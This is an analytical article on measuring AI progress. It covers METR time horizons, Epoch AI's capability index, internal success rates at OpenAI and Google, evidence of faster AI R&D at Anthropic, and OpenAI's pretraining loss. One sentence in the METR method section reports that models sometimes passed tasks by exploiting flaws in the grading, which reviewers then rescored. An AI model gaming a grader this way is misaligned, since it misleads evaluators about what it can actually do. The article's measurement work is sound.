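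A person who could rebuild such a program would almost certainly get better at a board game with practice. The contrast with AI shows that human abilities are an unreliable guide to which AI abilities go together. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can improve between games only by using notes or records of earlier ones. The result may therefore depend partly on how well the harness preserves that information, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. The result also predates GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026.

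Performance can be uneven even within one occupation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. From August to mid-October 2026, the estimated success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% on those that involved writing code for running and serving models. That is a gap of 2.4 in log-odds, while success on all tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose by 1.0 from March to October. The gap between the two kinds of work was thus more than twice the improvement over seven months, though part of the gap may reflect differences in task length.

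### From benchmarks to work inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks are meant to represent useful work, but they need clear instructions and a reliable way to grade the result, and real work often has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam tries to measure how much this matters by comparing horizons on METR's tasks with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google.

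According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. He then used the same models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's tasks, which were 41 times as long as Google's internal horizon and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also compared the companies' data with an estimate of the frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours, and got ratios of 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate both what AI can do in real research and how fast it is improving.

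The figures OpenAI has published allow a rough check. EconoTimes gives success rates without human intervention for two groups of research tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

To turn these into horizons, we can use a typical task length of 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second, the midpoints of the groups on a logarithmic scale. We can also assume that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. In October, that amount was 0.46. At that rate, agents would succeed 80% of the time on tasks 3.4 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes long.

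| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

This supports Naam's figure for OpenAI, but the figure depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon is eight times as long, because success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer. Agents often fail at short tasks and often succeed at long ones, so length explains only part of why tasks are hard for them.

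The 50% horizon is also more reliable because it lies close to the observed success rates, while the 80% horizon requires a long extrapolation. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 21 minutes in October, so these data cannot show how fast it grew. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. That is slower than on METR's tasks, where a doubling time of 3.6 months implies a factor of 3.8, but the difference is much smaller than the ratios for the 80% horizon suggest.

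The benchmark side of Naam's comparison has a problem too. He extrapolated his estimate of 26.7 hours from the ECI and used it in a comparison at 80% success. When METR tested public models directly in November, the longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues found was about 27 hours at 50% success. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so Naam's estimate is probably too high even for METR's own tasks. If so, part of the supposed gap between benchmarks and real work comes from his extrapolation overestimating performance on the benchmark.

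The 50% horizon is 27 hours on METR's tasks and 2.2 hours at OpenAI, which is still a large difference, a ratio of about 12. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on the more easily checked ones in METR's original set. But the two kinds of data differ in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects what the models can do.

Success means different things in METR's tests and in work at OpenAI. In a METR test, the model works alone on a fixed task and a grader checks the result, whereas a researcher at OpenAI can step in at any time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A count of unaided successes would exclude these tasks. Some of the agents would have failed without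 help, but a researcher may also have stepped in to save time or to change the request.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because the horizon measures the tasks that agents do reliably without guidance, while the announcement describes the longest tasks that they can sometimes do with it.

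Some of the researchers' requests may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. If 20% of the tasks in each group were impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Counting only the possible tasks, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the shorter group and 43.75% of the longer one. The October horizon would then rise from 2.2 to 4.1 hours at 50% success, and from 16 to 44 minutes at 80%.

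The human times are uncertain in both OpenAI's and METR's data. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks, left out those whose outcome was unclear, and estimated how long a person would have taken. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast horizons are growing than of their exact length.

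If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible and METR's horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3, correcting for both would reduce the ratio from 12 to about 3. But errors in the human times could just as easily widen the gap. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28–47%, which would widen it.

A ratio of two horizons also exaggerates some differences in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If the same is true of company tasks, a small improvement in ability would raise the horizon from 16 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 18. The ratio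 for Google would fall from 41 to about 12.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with Naam's general conclusion, though it does not confirm his ratios. It found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, but was automating some components of that work, with humans still involved. If the remaining work took as long as before, agents could become much better at those components without speeding up the whole process much.

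Neither company's data cover the whole frontier. Naam used little if any data from Anthropic, which he criticizes for publishing less detail than OpenAI. He lists as one objection that Anthropic may be far ahead.

Changes in what researchers delegate make it even harder to measure the pace of progress from company data. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have assigned different work to agents in October than in March. The rise in success rates understates the agents' progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they stopped delegating tasks at which agents kept failing. A company could avoid both distortions by setting aside a sample of real requests and giving it to each new model, with the same tools and no human help.

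## What do many releases and many tasks show about the pace?

On measures that cover many releases, language models have improved about twice as fast since 2023 or 2024 as before. Internal data from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest a second speedup since late 2025, but estimates of the new rate range from 1.1 to 7 times the earlier one, depending on what researchers measure and how. The two main public records are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, the ECI.

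### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that these people are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much faster.

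Next, METR connects the model to a harness, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time, t, in place of difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Its 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks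 and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step turns horizons into a pace. METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

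log₂ h = c + (release date ÷ D)

D is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon grows by the same factor every year.

Most of METR's tasks come from software work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### From seven months to 3.6

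In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that the time horizons of models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted these horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. On 29 January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. METR also compared the new results with those from the old task set.

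| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0, all releases | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, all releases | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0, releases since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, releases since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

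The new tasks left the estimated long-run doubling time almost unchanged but shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth. The shorter figure lies just inside the old estimate's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days, so the two estimates do not conflict. But someone who compared only the headline figures could mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster AI progress.

As models improved, the task set ran out of tasks they couldn't do, and the results began to depend more on how METR analyzed them. In March, METR (2026) described an error in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons had doubled six times over the period measured and only the last model's horizon needed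 the full correction, the doubling time would lengthen by roughly 6%. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is somewhat slower than the reported trend, but this is only a rough check because it uses two endpoints from different task sets.

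The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, about the January figures, had already estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing budgets. While that share is small, a developer can multiply the computing used for reinforcement learning without building new data centers. Once the share is large, that computing can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, also equals about tenfold growth a year, so it shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

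### Why the doubling time is sturdier than the horizon

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found doubling times much more robust than horizons. ErnestScribbler also questioned why METR treats the average human time for each task as exactly known, since the average may come from only a few attempts and leaves out people who failed. Accounting for the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation widened the confidence intervals around horizons by 14%.

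The doubling time holds up better because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log₂(kh) = log₂ k + log₂ h

The whole line moves up by log₂ k, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. With k = 2.3, the factor from that reanalysis, each horizon is off by 1.2 doublings.

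An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the people who did the longest tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did the shortest. An average person would then need 1.5 times as long on the longest tasks as METR recorded, and models would have advanced 0.6 doublings more than measured. Over six measured doublings, that would make the true doubling time about 9% shorter. The reanalysis also provides little evidence about the effect of task choice, which changed the recent doubling time by a fifth in January.

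Even a reliable estimate of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data with an item response model. All four described past results about equally well, but their forecasts were very different.

### How Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale

METR can compare old and new models because it runs them on the same tasks. Most benchmarks don't last long enough for that, and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI deals with this by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common.

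Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a discrimination of 1. Model A scores 27% on the easy benchmark and model B scores 73%, so B is two units more able than A. On the hard benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units more able than B. C is therefore four units more able than A, although the two never took the same test. The ECI does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, using a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that predict scores closest to the real ones.

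The fit leaves the units arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling the distances between them and halving the discriminations. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. One point on the index has no meaning on its own, but comparing the points gained in different years gives a relative pace.

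This method lets a new benchmark replace an old one that has saturated, as long as some models score between the floor and the ceiling on both. Whatever the benchmarks have in common also affects the ECI, including any training that developers did to raise scores on them.

### Two ways to divide the ECI record

Epoch AI has divided the record by date and by type of model, and both comparisons show the pace roughly doubling. The ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

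The date split follows whichever model holds the record, so its later rate includes the step up from non-reasoning to reasoning models. The type split uses a separate line for each group, so neither rate includes that step. The early rates also differ because the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, while Epoch AI's longest series starts a year earlier with GPT-3.5 and so includes the large improvement between the two models.

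The non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year also hides an uneven history:

| Best non-reasoning model | Release date | ECI | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 11.1 |

Progress was almost flat for a year, and then non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the next. Reasoning models can't fully explain the faster pace, because other models also began improving faster. Some of the techniques behind reasoning models may have improved non-reasoning models too.

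Whether progress among reasoning models appears to have accelerated depends on where the record is divided. If it is divided at GPT-5, released in August 2025, the frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If it is divided one release later, at GPT-5 Pro, the frontier gained 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, although GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher. A sound test for acceleration needs a rule for choosing the division that does not depend on the answer someone hopes to find.

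### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight possible curves. In the formulas for these curves, t is time and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

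| Curve | Score at time t | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | May jump and change with reasoning models |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a break | May change once, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
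| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A more flexible curve can always fit past data at least as well as a simpler one, even if its bend only follows noise. The quadratic, for example, becomes a straight line when c is zero. A curve that bends because of noise will usually forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on releases it had not used to fit that curve. It fitted the curve to the releases up to a certain date, measured the error over the following six months, added one more release and repeated the process. It also tried other forecast lengths, from the next release to a year ahead.

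Repeating the analysis with different sets of releases gave the same main conclusions. One version included only models that set a record, and another used the numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in a value for every day between records, so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single line did clearly worse than curves that allowed acceleration. The reasoning split did best overall, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up without identifying which curve it is following.

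The reasoning split deserves a little less credit for two reasons. Epoch AI already knew how well reasoning models had done when it proposed this curve, an advantage the quadratic, for instance, did not have. The three measures also overlap, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, so they are not three independent confirmations.

A jump and a faster trend lead to very different forecasts. The first reasoning model on the ECI frontier, o1-mini, scored about 7 points higher than the previous record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table uses that jump and Epoch AI's two rates to show how far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet the frontier would be under each explanation.

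| Time after September 2024 | Jump only (7 points, then 6 a year) | Faster trend only (14 a year) | Both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| 12 months | 13 | 14 | 21 | 20.0 |
| 21 months | 17.5 | 24.5 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

After a year, the first two explanations predict almost the same gain, so no one could have told them apart from the total alone. By the second year, their predictions differ widely. The combination stays close to the record throughout, though partly because its rates come from that same record. If there had only been a jump, people extrapolating from late 2024 would have expected far too much progress in 2026.

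Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which is why Epoch AI warns about work that is harder to check. WeirdML's tasks also involve code that a computer can score, so its result suggests that the speedup may not extend even to all programming.

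### Anthropic since October 2025

The speedup in Epoch AI's test began around 2024. On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence of another speedup, at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period comes after the ECI's April 2024 break, so the pace would have roughly doubled after already rising.

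The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval leaves out much of this variation because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

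When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanations that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Epoch AI's public ECI scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. Claude 3 Opus held the record in February 2024, but by late September 2025 Anthropic's best model was about 3 points behind GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 regained the record in June 2026.

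| Period | Anthropic's best public model | Best public model from any developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 points a year | 14.8 points a year |
| September 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 22.4 points a year | 18.0 points a year |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 1.2 |

By this comparison, Anthropic sped up far more than the frontier did. Both ratios are probably too high, because the second period ends on the day of a record. If that period ran to the end of July, with no newer record in Epoch AI's data, the ratios would drop to 1.4 and 1.0. A company that starts behind the frontier can improve much faster than before without the frontier speeding up.

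Unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting speedup from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models with no other change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Part of the rise would then be a one-off gain, and the lasting speedup would be smaller than METR's 1.9.

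Outsiders can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. METR saw more evidence than it could publish, which is a reason to give its judgment some weight beyond the AECI figure. The redactions are also a reason not to treat "about twice" as an exact result.

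Whether the speedup will last depends partly on its cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for this to be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Suppose that half of earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Suppose also that research labor and computing power for experiments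 matter equally in finding better methods:

progress in methods ∝ √(labor × experiments)

Tripling progress with the same number of experiments then takes nine times the labor. Cotra puts the figure at roughly ten, to allow for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. The closeness of the two figures makes the doubling more plausible, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and slightly different assumptions would greatly change the amount of labor required.

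News reports simplified the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR had measured only how quickly scores on well-specified tasks were rising.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported acceleration is in pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates it on text from its own codebase that it kept out of training:

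loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

N is the number of tokens. The loss, also called log-perplexity, would be zero for a perfect predictor. It has no pass/fail threshold, so a smooth improvement in prediction cannot appear as a sudden jump.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With the natural logarithm, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about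 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

Because the two lines meet at the break, this fit cannot represent a jump. A sudden improvement in a single model would instead make the second line steeper. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an explanation that involves such a jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The sharp fall would then be mostly delayed progress, followed by a few quick increases in training compute.

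Two years of progress at the old rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, which the new rate achieves in less than four months. gw's explanation therefore works only if OpenAI's difficulties had made the old rate unusually low, leaving a much larger backlog of progress. This is plausible, and it would make the factor of seven misleading, because it compares a recovery with a slump. Several more models would help show whether the acceleration is lasting or comes from a backlog, which should run out.

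The measurements may also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. Because that change came in 2024, it could distort the early trend but would not by itself produce a break in 2026.

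A bigger limitation is that developers improve a model only partly through pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the company's ECI score rose from 126 to 153. Nearly all of that improvement came from training after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A sharp fall in loss may therefore show that OpenAI has found a new source of progress, without its overall progress speeding up nearly as much.

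On the ECI, OpenAI's main models gained about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2, and about 13 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. That is an increase of about a quarter, but the uncertainty in the individual scores is large enough to account for it. These figures do not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may have benefited more from better pretraining.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later suggested, in a note of 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why the loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and a second capability index, the MCI, do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

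Other developers' data could show whether the break is specific to OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. The two companies' losses are hard to compare directly because loss depends on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. A change of slope within one company's record is easier to interpret if the company scores all its models on the same text in the same way.

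## Can gains at different levels of ability be compared in size?

Epoch AI found that the ECI has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. This comparison between gains by weaker and stronger models assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability at every level. If that is wrong, progress could appear to speed up merely because models had moved to a different part of the scale.

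### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppose three runners finish a race at 10:20, 10:22 and 10:40. Their places form an *ordinal* scale, which gives only the order and not the gaps between them. The clock times form an *interval* scale, on which differences also have meaning. The gap between the second and third runners was 18 minutes, nine times the gap between the first two. To work out how many times as long one runner took as another, we also need the start time. If the race started at 10:00, the runners took 20, 22 and 40 minutes. Those times form a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero, so we can divide them to find that the last runner took twice as long as the winner.

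"This model is better than the last one" is a claim about order, so an ordinal scale is enough. "This release was a bigger leap than the last" compares two differences, which takes at least an interval scale. Suppose three successive releases score 10, 20 and 40 on some test, and we rewrite the scores in ways that keep their order:

| Form of the score | First release | Second release | Third release | Second gain compared with the first |
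|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 40 | Twice as large |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Equal |
| −100 ÷ score | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | Half as large |

The same results can show progress speeding up, holding steady or slowing down, depending on which form of the score is used. Choosing among them requires a reason to think that one form of the score rises in proportion to ability.

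### The units of the ECI

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that neither this index nor any other current measure has units that can be compared this way. A score would have to be proportional to what the test measures, which would in turn have to be proportional to what people care about. Faster runners tend to be better at football, for example, but someone who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at it.

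The ECI's units come from Epoch AI's assumption that benchmark scores rise with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. If scores instead rose in a straight line from 0% to 100%, the first gain would take more than three times as much ability as the second. Lewis writes that Ho and colleagues tried both curves on the ECI's data and found that they fit about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

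Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. Comparisons between particular releases are less reliable. Ho and colleagues' original fit made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data had distorted the older scores. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the steps depend on the assumptions of the fit, so they need not match people's impressions.

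### A bend that two measures may share

A larger problem is that people design benchmarks to separate current models. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived that year. Suppose that models gain one unit a year in reasoning and half a unit in everything else. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 0.75 units a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 0.9 units a year, even though models are improving no faster.

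Lewis sees signs of such a change in the ECI. Benchmarks from 2024 onward average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ECI's formula can correct for differences in discrimination, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

METR's time horizons may have a similar flaw. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. Tests with longer chains of steps tend to separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply, so steady progress would raise scores faster once models had mastered the short tasks. The share of tasks that models complete did start to rise faster at about that point, around 2024. The bends in the ECI and the time horizon could therefore both come from harder reasoning tests entering the record at the same time as reasoning models. If so, the agreement between the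 two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

WeirdML, a single benchmark with lower discrimination, shows no acceleration, which fits this explanation but also fits Epoch AI's own explanations. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the benchmarks would look the same if they had become more discriminating and the ECI had corrected for it properly. Recalculating the ECI from only the older or only the newer benchmarks might help, but Lewis did not try it because, with so little data, noise could hide even a real acceleration.

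### Hours or doublings

The choice of scale matters most for time horizons, because people read them in both hours and doublings. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes.

| Step | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 289 | 6.2 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

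Measured in minutes, one version update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and concludes that ability cannot be proportional to minutes. Measured in doublings, the update was somewhat above the trend and about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

These two horizons are very uncertain. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. On the remaining tasks, the update would have added roughly 140 minutes, far less than all earlier progress.

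But Lewis's objection does not depend on this pair of models, because whenever a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, the last four months of progress, measured in hours, would always exceed all earlier progress.

Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because of how people work. A person's time on a task may multiply with each equal step in difficulty:

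time ∝ 10^(difficulty − the person's ability)

If a model's ability rose steadily, the length of the tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take people, would then grow exponentially. Research on human test takers supports this pattern, since their completion times vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on maintenance tasks from its codebase. This is weaker support because the engineers already knew the code.

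If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to a scale of ability than the horizon itself is. The same numbers fit the view that time is the proper unit and that ability grows exponentially. On that view, a child who progresses from multiplication tables to a doctorate in mathematics is also improving exponentially.

### Is every tenfold increase equally hard?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in their October 2026 analysis of METR's data. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, f:

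ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is a system's ability, t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for all the systems and can never fall as tasks get longer.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the curve were completely flat in that range, a system that succeeded on half of 3-minute tasks would also succeed on half of 30-minute tasks, and a tiny improvement could multiply its horizon by ten.

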